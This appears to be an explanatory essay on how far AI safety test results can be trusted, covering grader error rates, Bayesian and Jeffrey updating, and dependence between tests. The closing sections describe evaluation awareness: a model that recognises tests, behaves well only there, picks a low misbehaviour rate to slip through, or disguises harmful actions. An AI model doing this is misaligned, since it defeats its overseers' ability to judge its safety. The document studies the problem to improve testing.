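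The denominator in the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.88 here and would be zero for a grader that guesses. A small denominator magnifies every error in the inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the denominator can also vary with the model under test. When one AI judge marked answers to biology exam questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model to both could make the worse model look better, with apparent statistical confidence. These weren't safety tests, but the result is relevant to the earlier assumption that the company's log reader is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models. The company should check that assumption on marked logs from both kinds of model.

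*Catching One in Five* (2026), on graders that check customer-transaction agents, concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives no information about the true rate without independent human data. This is right if the grader's sensitivity is unknown. If it is known, the evaluator can divide the upper bound on the flagged rate by the sensitivity to get an upper bound on the true rate. With a grader that catches one violation in five, zero flags in 520 prompts gives a bound of 2.9% instead of 0.57%.

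These error rates apply to single jobs, whereas the company's 95% is the probability that the log reader gets the verdict on the whole test right. If errors are independent, a grader with a specificity of 0.98 per job would pass only 1.8% of models that left every check on in all 200 jobs. To pass 95% of these models, it could wrongly flag only about one clean job in 3,900. Its accuracy on models that should fail depends on how many checks they switched off. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it would miss 10% of models that switched off one check but only 0.1% of those that switched off three.

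### Measured error rates

Several recent papers compared AI graders with human ones on safety tasks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a classifier trained for the job and three general-purpose chat models on 596 responses. *SARSteer* (2025) checked its grader on 500 responses from audio models, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked one on 270. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) covered 5,000 decisions about whether a response was harmful in a given category.

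| Grader | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 97% | not given | 17% |
| Three chat models in the same paper | 6% to 65% | not given | 6% to 19% |
| *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% | 19% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 87% | about 13% | 6% |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 48% | 5% | 77% |

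Some of these percentages differ from the published ones because the papers used the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 missed violations out of all 270 responses. Only about 194 were unsafe, so the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe responses. *SARSteer* similarly divides its three misses by 500 instead of by the 186 unsafe responses. Evaluators should recalculate published error rates from the counts before using them.

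Overall accuracy can be equally misleading. The grader in the last row correctly judged whether a response was harmful about 94% of the time. But only 2.9% of the decisions involved a harmful response, so a program that always printed "pass" would have been right 97% of the time.

Error rates also vary with the judge and the material being judged. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, found that three of its AI judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, one by as much as twenty to one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges that had done well on ordinary data were close to chance on responses to adversarial attacks. The evaluator therefore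 needs error rates measured on the same kind of material as the test.

Human graders also disagree. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority verdict of five AI judges with that of three people on 500 responses, and the verdicts matched on 92.2%. The paper attributes most of the 39 disagreements about harm to borderline severity, and only about one in eight to clear mistakes by the AI judges.

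A simple first check is to test the grader on examples whose answers are obvious. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) required its judge to give a low alignment score to a known misaligned reference and a high score to an aligned one before it scored the experimental models. The judge gave them 0 and 95, and flagged none of 400 responses from the original model. This check can expose a broken grader, but it doesn't measure how often a working grader errs on hard cases.

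The company's 95% is optimistic by these standards, though its log reader has an easier job. It is usually easier to tell whether a program switched off a check than whether a paragraph is harmful.

### Why 95% confidence is not y = 0.95

After a clean run of 200 jobs, the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent switches off checks in at most 1.5% of such jobs. In Jeffrey's rule, y is the probability that the model truly passed in those 200 jobs. The 95% is a different quantity, because it is the confidence in a bound on how often the agent would switch off checks in further jobs of the same kind. If the engineers read every log and became certain of the pass, y would be 1 and the bound would still be 1.5% at 95% confidence.

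The 95% means that if the rate were 1.5% or higher, a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance. The company wants the probability that the rate is below 1.5% given a clean run, which is a different quantity. The company also chooses the confidence level, so it could claim 99% confidence by raising the bound to 2.3%, without having learned anything more about the model.

To get a probability for the rate, the company needs a prior over the agent's possible rates. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives almost exactly 95%. Laplace's rule uses the same prior. This prior assumes a 50% chance, before the test, that the agent switches off checks in more than half its jobs, which few developers would believe of a model they were about to release.

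The answer changes with the prior. Suppose the company is sure that the rate is either 0.1% or 2%. If it considers these equally likely before the test, a clean run makes it 98% sure that the rate is below 1.5%. If it gives the lower rate only a 5% chance before the test, the same run makes it 71% sure.

The company could make 95% the right value for y by redefining a true pass as "the rate is below 1.5%" and adopting the uniform prior. It would then need new values for x and z, because a true pass would mean something different.

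### Asking for a probability

No test supplies the prior probability that the model is safe, and many other claims in a safety assessment also rest on judgement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on such claims. They applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Assessors using this method first check the argument's logic and search for objections, then assign probabilities to its lowest-level claims and combine them into a probability for the conclusion.

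One of those claims was that the developer would take the system offline within a day if the safety case stopped being true. Its probability depends on what executives would do if shutting it down would cost them money, and nobody can measure that in advance.

For such judgements, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, then revise them after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. Their experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates was below 10 percentage points. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened.

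They then asked the panel how likely each of eight objections to the safety case was to hold up. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When they repeated the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

That consistency makes the procedure reproducible, but it is weak evidence that the numbers are right. Copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The panel also gave nearly the same figure for seven quite different objections, which is suspicious. It had given less extreme forecasts than Metaculus on the earlier questions too, so it may favour middling answers.

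Even good judges would struggle to be as precise as the method requires. In one small part of the argument, with seven judged probabilities, each had to be about 99.3% for the combined figure to reach 95%. A panel whose answers vary by several percentage points can't distinguish 99.3% from 95%. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, say that the final probabilities have little meaning on their own and recommend using them only for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to work on next. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews about safety cases with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

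Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise useful because it exposed weak points in the argument. They also warn that developers who write their own safety cases tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, and recommend that outsiders search for flaws. For the same reason, the team that built the model shouldn't be the only one to choose the prior.

A record of earlier models is a better starting point than an unaided guess. If six of the company's last eight agents were safe in use, Laplace's rule gives a prior of 7/10. The company would still have to judge whether the new agent is enough like the old ones for that record to apply.

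### How much the prior changes the answer

Every quantity in Jeffrey's rule (x, z and y) depends on the prior. In the table, only the prior changes, and the company's test and log reader stay the same.

| Prior P(S) | x | z | y after a reported pass | New P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.692 | 0.027 | 0.870 | 0.606 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.982 | 0.961 |

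An evaluator who changes the prior but keeps x, z and y at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.95 will get 0.86 every time and may wrongly conclude that the prior doesn't matter. Working in odds avoids this mistake because the likelihood ratio of a reported pass is about 6.1 in all three rows.

In this example, the prior matters more than the other uncertainties. Changing it from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the posterior from 0.61 to 0.96. Reading every log to become certain of the pass would raise the posterior only from 0.86 to 0.90, and varying the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.95 would move it from 0.79 to 0.90. The prior would matter less with a more discriminating test. With a likelihood ratio of 200, priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would give posteriors of 0.980, 0.995 and 0.999.

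When people can't agree on a prior, the company can publish the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own. It can also work backwards from the release threshold to find the lowest prior that would justify release. If releasing an unsafe model is five times as bad as a needless delay, a reported pass justifies release only if the prior was at least 0.45. If it is a hundred times as bad, the prior had to be at least 0.94. The committee then has to decide whether anyone had good reason, before the test, to be at least 94% sure that the agent was safe.

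## Combining several uncertain tests

Developers usually run many tests before they release a model. Suppose a developer has run ten, and all ten are reported as passes. Their value as evidence of safety depends on how the tests are related, which the developer may know very little about. It can start by working out what it can claim without that knowledge.

### What ten probable passes guarantee

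Suppose that, after all ten reports, the company is 95% sure for each test that the model truly passed it, and 99% sure that a model that truly passes all ten is safe. The company can argue by modus ponens from "this model truly passed all ten" to "this model is safe", but it needs a probability that the model truly passed all ten.

The company has ten doubts of 5% each. In the worst case no two of them overlap, so they add up to 50%, and the probability that the model passed everything is only 0.5. For n tests with probabilities y₁ to yₙ, the guaranteed probability of passing them all is

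$$\sigma=\max\{0,\;y_1+\dots+y_n-(n-1)\}$$

and the bounds on safety become

$$x\sigma\;\le\;P(S)\;\le\;x\sigma+1-\sigma$$

where x is now the probability of safety given a true pass on every test. The table uses y = 0.95 for each test and x = 0.99 throughout.

| Number of tests | Guaranteed probability of passing all | Lowest P(S) | Highest P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.941 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.891 | 0.991 |
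| 5 | 0.75 | 0.743 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With twenty tests, the company can guarantee nothing, although each pass is 95% likely.

In *Degradation in Probability Logic* (2014), Christian Wallmann and Gernot Kleiter call this widening degradation. More tests would normally raise x, but a higher x doesn't narrow the interval, whose width is 1 − σ. A test adds no width only if its result is certain. To guarantee a 0.95 probability that the model passed all ten tests, the company would need to be 99.5% sure of each pass.

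The true probability of passing all ten could be well above 0.5. If errors in the ten results were independent, it would be about 0.60. If they all came from one source, such as a log reader that either works on this model or doesn't, it would be 0.95. Shared errors make it more likely that the model passed all ten, but they make ten reported passes weaker evidence of safety, since one mistake could have produced them all.

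The values of y must also reflect all the evidence the company now has. The original log reader's report made the company 95% sure of a true pass when it had only that report. If ten such tests were independent for safe models and for unsafe ones, ten reported passes would make the model almost certainly safe, and a reported pass for a safe model is true with probability 0.994. The guarantee would then be 0.94 instead of 0.5. However, the company can't raise y from 0.95 to 0.994 without assuming independence, which it was trying to avoid.

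### Two certain passes

The problem remains even when the results are certain. Suppose the engineers read every log and establish that the model passed two tests. As with the original test, safe models pass each one 90% of the time and unsafe models pass 10% of the time. One certain pass raises the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.9. What is the probability after two?

The rates for the separate tests don't determine how many models pass both. Here are some possibilities for 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe models:

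| How the tests are related | Safe models passing both | Unsafe models passing both | P(S) after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 800 | 100 | 0.889 |
| Second test always repeats the first result | 900 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Independent for safe models and for unsafe ones | 810 | 10 | 0.988 |
| Best case | 800 to 900 | 0 | 1 |

In the worst case, each test fails a different 100 safe models, but the same 100 unsafe models pass both. Wallmann and Kleiter give the general lower bound. If safe models pass test i with probability βᵢ and unsafe ones with probability γᵢ, then

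$$P(S\mid T_1,\dots,T_n)\ge\frac{P(S)\,(\beta_1+\dots+\beta_n-(n-1))}{P(S)\,(\beta_1+\dots+\beta_n-(n-1))+P(U)\,\min\gamma_i}$$

as long as the numerator is positive, and otherwise the bound is zero. For two tests it gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.889. With three passes the bound falls to 0.875, with nine to 0.5 and with ten to zero. At ten, it is possible that every safe model fails exactly one test, so that no safe model passes them all.

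The bound covers every possible relation between the tests, including very strange ones, so it doesn't show that the second test did any harm. In the worst case, 900 safe models pass the first test and 800 of those (89%) pass the second. All 100 unsafe models that pass the first test also pass the second, so a second pass is slight evidence against safety. The 100 models that pass the first test and fail the second are all safe. To accept this case, the company would have to believe that failing the second test proves that a model which passed the first is safe.

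Few evaluators would believe this about their own test. If the company assumes that, among models that passed the first test, safe ones are at least as likely as unsafe ones to pass the second, the lower bound returns to 0.9. This assumption is much weaker than independence and easier to defend, but under it the second test doesn't raise the bound. To get above 0.9, the company has to show that the second test catches some of the unsafe models that the first one missed.

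A much better test can raise the bound without any such assumption. In one of Wallmann and Kleiter's examples, the prior probability is 0.9, and two almost uninformative results leave it at about 0.898 or 0.899. They then add a result that has a 98% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false, and the bounds rise to 0.99988 and 0.99991. Most of this increase comes from the new result. The formula implies that the guaranteed minimum after several passes is never higher than the probability after passing only the test with the best detection rate. Unless the company knows something about how the tests are related, it can't show that a set of tests is better than the best test in it.

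### Why the company can't ignore the second result

The company knows the results of both tests, so its estimate of the model's safety should use both. Reporting only the first test would give exactly 0.9, which looks better than "at least 0.889", but 0.9 is the probability that a model is safe when it has passed the first test and its second result is unknown.

The principle of total evidence requires the company to base its probability on everything it knows, even if the result is less precise. Wallmann and Kleiter warn that choosing the narrowest interval leads to overconfidence, because the full evidence doesn't support that much precision.

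The danger is greater when the extra evidence counts against the hypothesis. In another of their examples, three statements have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if all three are true. Its probability is therefore between 0.52 and 0.87. A fourth statement has a probability of 0.8, and the hypothesis has a probability of only 0.1 if all four are true. The interval is now 0.045 to 0.595, which is wider but much lower. If the fourth statement were "the model tried to switch off a check and the system blocked it", a company that kept the narrower interval would be hiding the most important thing it had learned.

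The company could keep all its premises instead of replacing old ones. Adding premises can't widen the interval, because a premise can only rule possibilities out, but the new test may then contribute nothing. In an example from Wallmann and Kleiter, a first statement has a probability of 0.7, and the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if that statement is true. This puts the hypothesis's probability between 0.56 and 0.86. A second statement has a probability of 0.8, and the hypothesis still has a probability of 0.8 if both statements are true. Replacing the first conditional probability with this new one widens the interval to between 0.4 and 0.9. Keeping both gives 0.56 to 0.86 again, the same interval as the first statement alone.

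As with the detection rate, the company must use the current value of P(S|T₁), which rises from 0.9 to 0.988 once the company is certain that the model passed an independent second test.

### Several tests in modus tollens

*Degradation in Probability Logic* also extends Wagner's bound for modus tollens to several tests, and the lower bound there doesn't have to fall as the number grows. The conditional premise is that an unsafe model would fail every test. Even one true pass counts against that, so the company can use the pass it is most sure of. If D is the probability that an unsafe model fails all the tests and y_max is the highest of the probabilities of a true pass, then

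$$P(S)\ge 1-\frac{1-y_{\max}}{D}\qquad\text{if } y_{\max}+D>1$$

Suppose that 5% of the company's 10,000 customised versions truly fail each test. If 90% of the unsafe versions fail every test, at least 94.4% of the versions are safe, whether there are two tests or ten.

D normally falls as the company adds tests, because an unsafe version is less likely to fail all ten than to fail one. If each of two tests catches 90% of unsafe versions, the share that fails both could be as low as 80%, and the guaranteed share of safe versions drops to 93.75%. With ten such tests, it might be that no unsafe version fails them all, so the guaranteed share would be zero.

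In practice, a reviewer is more likely to argue that an unsafe model would have failed *at least one* test. That argument also needs the premise that the model passed every test, so the doubts about the individual tests add up again. Suppose every unsafe version fails at least one of ten tests. If 5% of the versions fail each test, up to half could have failed at least one, so the company can guarantee only that at least half are safe. But the company has the logs for every version, so it can count how many failed at least one test instead of assuming the worst case. If 8% did, at most 8% of the versions are unsafe.

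### When the order of updates changes the answer

Test results often arrive one at a time, and an evaluator who applies Jeffrey's rule to each in turn can get a different answer by taking them in a different order.

Suppose the company thinks that a model has a 0.4 probability of truly passing both of two tests, a 0.4 probability of failing both, and a 0.1 probability of each mixed result. These figures are realistic, since two tests like the original one would give 0.41 and 0.09 if their results were independent among safe models and among unsafe ones. One reviewer reads the logs of the first test and is 95% sure that the model passed it, while another reads the logs of the second and is 60% sure that it passed. The company applies Jeffrey's rule to each reviewer's figure, rescaling the probabilities so that the chance of passing that test matches the figure.

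| Step | Pass both | Pass only first | Pass only second | Fail both | P(T₁) | P(T₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set P(T₁) to 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Then set P(T₂) to 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.330 | 0.008 | 0.070 | 0.923 | 0.6 |
| *Reverse order:* set P(T₂) to 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Then set P(T₁) to 0.95 | 0.814 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.95 | 0.828 |

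The same two figures leave the probability of passing the second test at 0.6 in one order and 0.828 in the other.

This happens because the company starts from a different probability in each order. Once it is 95% sure that the model passed the first test, it expects a pass on the second with probability 0.77, so moving to 0.6 counts against the model. If the company enters 0.6 first, it moves up from 0.5, which counts in the model's favor.

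Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* reports a 1982 result by Diaconis and Zabell. They proved that the order of two updates does not matter if and only if updating on either test leaves the probability of passing the other unchanged. Two tests of the same safety property will almost never meet this condition, because passing one raises the probability that the model is safe, and therefore the probability that it will pass the other.

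### Entering what each report adds

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on the foundations of probability, had identified the source of the trouble in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A new probability such as 0.6 reflects both the latest evidence and what the person already believed.

Hartry Field's 1978 remedy was to enter a number for the strength of the new evidence, as Pearl's method later did. Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) uses the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the new odds to the old odds. When the evidence is a report with known error rates, the Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio.

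If both reviewers started from even odds and looked only at their own logs, their figures correspond to ratios of 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The company multiplies each case with a first pass by 19 and each case with a second pass by 1.5:

| | Before | Multiplied by | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 0.4 | 19 × 1.5 | 11.4 | 0.823 |
| Pass only first | 0.1 | 19 | 1.9 | 0.137 |
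| Pass only second | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| Fail both | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.029 |

The probability of a first pass is now 0.960, and the probability of a second pass is 0.834. Both are higher than in the reviewers' own reports because each pass makes the other more likely. The order of the reports can't matter, because 19 × 1.5 is the same as 1.5 × 19.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) explain in *Jeffrey Pooling* that updating on two uncertain tests gives the same final probabilities whichever test comes first, provided each test's Bayes factors are the same in both orders. If all four combinations of test results are possible at the start, the final probabilities agree only when the Bayes factors are the same.

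The ratio has to be one of odds. Jeffrey once proposed the simpler method of dividing the new probability by the old one, but Wagner shows that this can produce numbers that aren't probabilities. In the company's example, the first reviewer raised the probability of a pass from 0.5 to 0.95, a factor of 1.9. If the reports arrive in the reverse order, the probability is already 0.56 when she reports, and multiplying it by 1.9 gives 1.064, which is greater than 1. Jeffrey later found that rescaling the results repairs the method, but he never published the correction.

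Daniel Garber raised another objection to Field's proposal in 1980. If a piece of evidence always has the same strength, someone could become nearly certain just by repeating it. Running the same log reader twice on the same log would give a ratio of 19 × 19 = 361 and raise the probability of a true pass from 0.5 to 0.997. Field invited this objection by interpreting his number as the direct effect of a stimulus on the senses. Wagner keeps the mathematics but interprets the factor as what the evaluator learned. The evaluator learns nothing new by running a deterministic program again on the same log, so the second run has a factor of one.

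The same care applies to opinions. Suppose the company gives a true pass a probability of 0.4 and an outside reviewer gives it 0.8. Averaging gives 0.6, but Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that averaging two people's probabilities and then applying Jeffrey's rule can make the order of several opinions matter. Multiplying the odds avoids this. Here 2:3 times 4:1 is 8:3, or a probability of 0.73. It is the only method that always avoids order effects among those that meet four conditions:

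- if one person is at 50%, raising the other's probability raises the result;
- two people at 50% stay at 50%;
- small changes in the inputs never cause a jump in the result;
- it makes no difference which person holds which opinion.

The last condition suits people who are equally competent and well informed. Even for such people, multiplying their odds assumes that their opinions rest on separate evidence. If the reviewer and the company's engineer read the same 200 logs, multiplying their odds would count those logs twice.

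### Is order dependence a fault?

Some philosophers think Jeffrey's rule needs no repair. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argued that swapping the two numbers doesn't swap the experiences behind them. As the table showed, someone who arrives at 0.6 from 0.77 has had a different experience from someone who arrives there from 0.5. Only the information in the experiences should be independent of order, and the rule doesn't violate that.

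Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that this defence replaces one fault with another. If the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are the new probabilities, changing their order changes the answer. If Lange is right about what the inputs represent, they are the wrong kind of input, unlike the evidence used in ordinary conditioning.

Lange seems right about why the answers differ, but Cassell's complaint matters more to an evaluator. Someone who reads 0.6 in a file can't tell what the reviewer already knew when she wrote it, so the company should record that whenever it asks for a probability.

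If the second reviewer knew about the first test and took it into account, her 0.6 replaces the company's 0.77, and the company should enter the first test's figure before hers. If she saw only the second test's logs, the company should convert her figure into a ratio. If the company instead asks one person to judge both tests together, she may give 95% and 60% as her final figures. Neither order in the table preserves both figures, but the company can alternate the two updates until both stop changing. Here, that gives a 0.595 probability that the model passed both tests.

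Sometimes the order of the tests is part of the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion if you consult him first, but adopts wild views if you consult him second, because he feels insulted. Similarly, a human grader who has just found a violation may read the next log more suspiciously. Using likelihood ratios doesn't remove that effect, because the grader's error rates have changed. The company could avoid it by giving each test to a different grader or by shuffling the logs.

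### Grouping tests and modelling the dependence

Before the company can combine its tests, it needs some idea of how they are related. It can start by listing what they share, most importantly the tasks, the grader and the elicitation (the instructions, tools and number of attempts that evaluators use to bring out the behaviour they are testing for). It should group tests that share any of these and work out how a shared fault would affect their results.

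Shared tasks are the simplest case. Suppose the company gets two reported passes from tests like the original one. A reported pass has a probability of 0.86 from a safe model and 0.14 from an unsafe one. Let q be the probability that the second test merely repeats the first result, because its jobs are close copies. Otherwise, the second result is independent for safe models and for unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio of two reported passes is then

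$$\frac{0.86\,\bigl(q+0.86(1-q)\bigr)}{0.14\,\bigl(q+0.14(1-q)\bigr)}$$

| q | Likelihood ratio | P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 0.974 |
| 0.2 | 17.5 | 0.946 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.86 |

With a small overlap between the tests (q = 0.2), the probability that the model is unsafe is about twice what it would be if the tests were independent.

Using the same grader for every test also limits the evidence. Suppose the tasks are unrelated, but the log reader is wrong about 5% of models and makes the same mistake about them on every test. A safe model then gets two reported passes with probability 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.77, and an unsafe one with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 15.4 instead of 37.7, so from even odds the probability of safety is 0.939. Further reported passes push the ratio towards the log reader's own ratio of 19,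 but never past it, so the probability of safety can't rise above 0.95 however many tests the company runs with this log reader. Having someone read the logs of the existing tests would help more than running new ones.

A similar limit can arise when all the tests elicit behavior in the same way. Suppose 5% of unsafe models switch off checks only when working in a programming language that none of the tests uses. Those models pass every test, so the likelihood ratio of any number of passes is at most 1/0.05 = 20. The company could not remove this limit by running a thousand more jobs in the languages it already covers, but a few dozen jobs in the missing language might remove it.

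The company made up the numbers in these probability models, including q. To measure dependence between the tests, it has to run them all on the same set of AI models, because separate pass rates give no information about that dependence. Suppose 90% of AI models pass each of ten tests, and this one has passed nine. Wallmann and Kleiter's bounds allow any probability from 0 to 1 that it passes the tenth. For example, a different tenth of the models might fail each test, in which case a model that has passed nine is certain to fail the last. The bounds can still become this wide if we assume that only the number of passes matters, and not which tests they came from.

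Positive controls help the company measure how often the second test catches unsafe models that the first one missed. If it catches half of those controls, the company should use a detection rate of 0.5 for the second test, even if that test catches 90% of unsafe models overall. The company also needs to know how often the second test flags safe models that passed the first. It should expect both rates to be uncertain, because few controls will have passed the first test.

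### Reporting the answer with and without independence

The company should report more than one answer because it is usually uncertain how much the tests depend on each other. Suppose it has four reported passes. Three of the tests use the same log reader and variations on the same jobs. An outside firm wrote and graded the fourth.

| Assumption | P(S) after four reported passes |
|---|---|
| None | at least 0.759 |
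| All four tests repeat one result | 0.86 |
| The first three count as one test, and the fourth is independent | 0.974 |
| All four are independent | 0.9993 |

The company can compare these figures with the probability of safety it requires for release. If releasing an unsafe model is five times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 0.833, and the company can release the model even if the four tests together give no more evidence than one, provided it can rule out the unusual cases in which a further pass is evidence against safety. If releasing an unsafe model is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 0.952. The decision then depends on whether the outside firm's test is independent, so the committee should find out how the firm chose its jobs and checked its results.

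If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad, the company needs 0.990, and only the last row reaches it. The case for release would then depend on treating the first three tests as independent, although the company knows they use the same jobs and log reader.

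## When the model recognises the test or is selected for passing it

The calculations so far assume that an unsafe model behaves in a test roughly as it would at work. A model that can tell the two apart could leave every check on during all 200 test jobs and start switching them off after release. The log reader would correctly report that the model passed the test, and engineers who read every log would agree.

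*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The readings could be accurate and still be poor evidence of what the cars emitted on the road. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when an AI model recognises that it is being tested.

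### How recognition changes the numbers

Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the company's test, and always behaves well when it does. It now truly fails with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, half the old detection rate, and truly passes with probability 0.55. The log reader still errs one time in twenty, so an unsafe model gets a reported pass with probability 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.545. For a safe model the figure is still 0.86. From even odds,

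$$P(S\mid R)=\frac{0.86}{0.86+0.545}=0.61$$

The log reader's errors lowered the company's confidence only from 0.90 to 0.86. The model's recognition of the test lowers it further, to 0.61. Better grading hardly helps, because even if the engineers read every log and become certain that the model passed, the probability that it is safe rises only to 0.62.

| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the test | Detection rate d | P(S) after a certain pass | P(S) after a reported pass |
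|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

If unsafe models always recognise the test and therefore always pass, a pass is no evidence of safety. In the last row, a pass is slight evidence against safety, because safe models sometimes fail and unsafe ones never do. If safe models also always passed, the company's confidence would stay at 0.5.

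The company could easily miss the drop in d. If it measured its 0.9 on positive controls that don't recognise tests, the figure is correct for unsafe models of that kind but too high for unsafe models in general. To correct the figure, the company would also need controls that recognise the test and behave well in it, and some idea of how common such models are among unsafe ones.

The effect on d depends on whether the model recognises the whole test or only some of the jobs. Suppose it recognises each job independently half the time, and misbehaves at its usual rate in the 100 or so it doesn't recognise. This is equivalent to a test of about 100 jobs, which an unsafe model passes with probability √0.1, or 0.32. So d falls to 0.68, and a reported pass gives a probability of safety of 0.72. The company could restore d to 0.9 by running 400 jobs. But if the model has a 50% chance of recognising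 the whole test, extra jobs of the same kind cannot raise d above 0.5.

### A model that chooses when to misbehave

Kovařík and colleagues work through a case much like the company's. A developer runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 jobs only if the tests turn up no insecure code. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one would rather write insecure code once it is in use. Before testing, the developer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

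Their first calculation, which they call naive, assumes that a misaligned assistant writes bad code in 1% of jobs, both in tests and in use. Such an assistant would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so if an assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned are less than 1 in 20,000. This result depends on the 1% rate staying fixed.

The assumption of a fixed rate does not hold if the assistant can always tell a test from a real job and its goals concern only what happens in use. A misaligned assistant would then comply in every test, so a clean run leaves the odds at 50:50.

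The paper then supposes that tests and real jobs look exactly alike, so a misaligned assistant must choose a single rate of bad code for both. It gets caught if the rate is too high and gains nothing if the rate is zero. If complying in use is worth the same to it as never being released, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. If it passes, it would write about ten pieces of bad code in 10,000 jobs.

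The same clean run that seemed to make alignment nearly certain now raises its probability only from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. More tests wouldn't increase that figure, because a misaligned assistant would write bad code less often to match and still pass about 37% of the time. But more tests would reduce the harm, because a misaligned assistant that passed 100,000 of them would write bad code an average of about 0.1 times in 10,000 jobs. Most misaligned assistants that passed would then count as safe under a definition like the company's, which concerns what the model does over six months.

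The 37% figure is sensitive to small changes in the assistant's incentives. If the assistant gets even 0.2% as much value from complying in use as from writing bad code, the paper's formula puts its best rate of misbehaviour at zero, and it behaves well everywhere. The model is therefore more useful for showing how incentives work than for supplying a number for a safety case. Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying its results to cases where its assumptions fail.

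Real tests probably lie between these extremes, with occasional clues about whether the model is being tested or used for real work. If real jobs often contain something that could never occur in a test, a misaligned model can pass every test, however many the developer runs, by complying until it sees such a clue. If the clues are mostly in the tests, their absence suggests real use, and a model that misbehaves when it sees none can be caught by a test without clues. A developer who wants to make tests more realistic therefore has to look for features of real work that the tests lack, as well as signs of artificiality in the tests.

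Even a test that looks real can only detect harm that the evaluator can recognise. In another version of the calculation, the assistant can also take a harmful action that the evaluator can't distinguish from compliance. A misaligned assistant then never needs to comply, because the disguised action is no riskier for it and serves its aims better.

Some people expect that developers will always be able to make convincing tests, or to detect deception by examining a model's internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues regard this as speculation about how future methods will perform on future models. They are also unpersuaded that testing will inevitably fail for very advanced systems and so only creates false security.

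### How often models recognise tests

Citing Anthropic's system card (the technical report published with a model), Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The model told safety researchers it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening.

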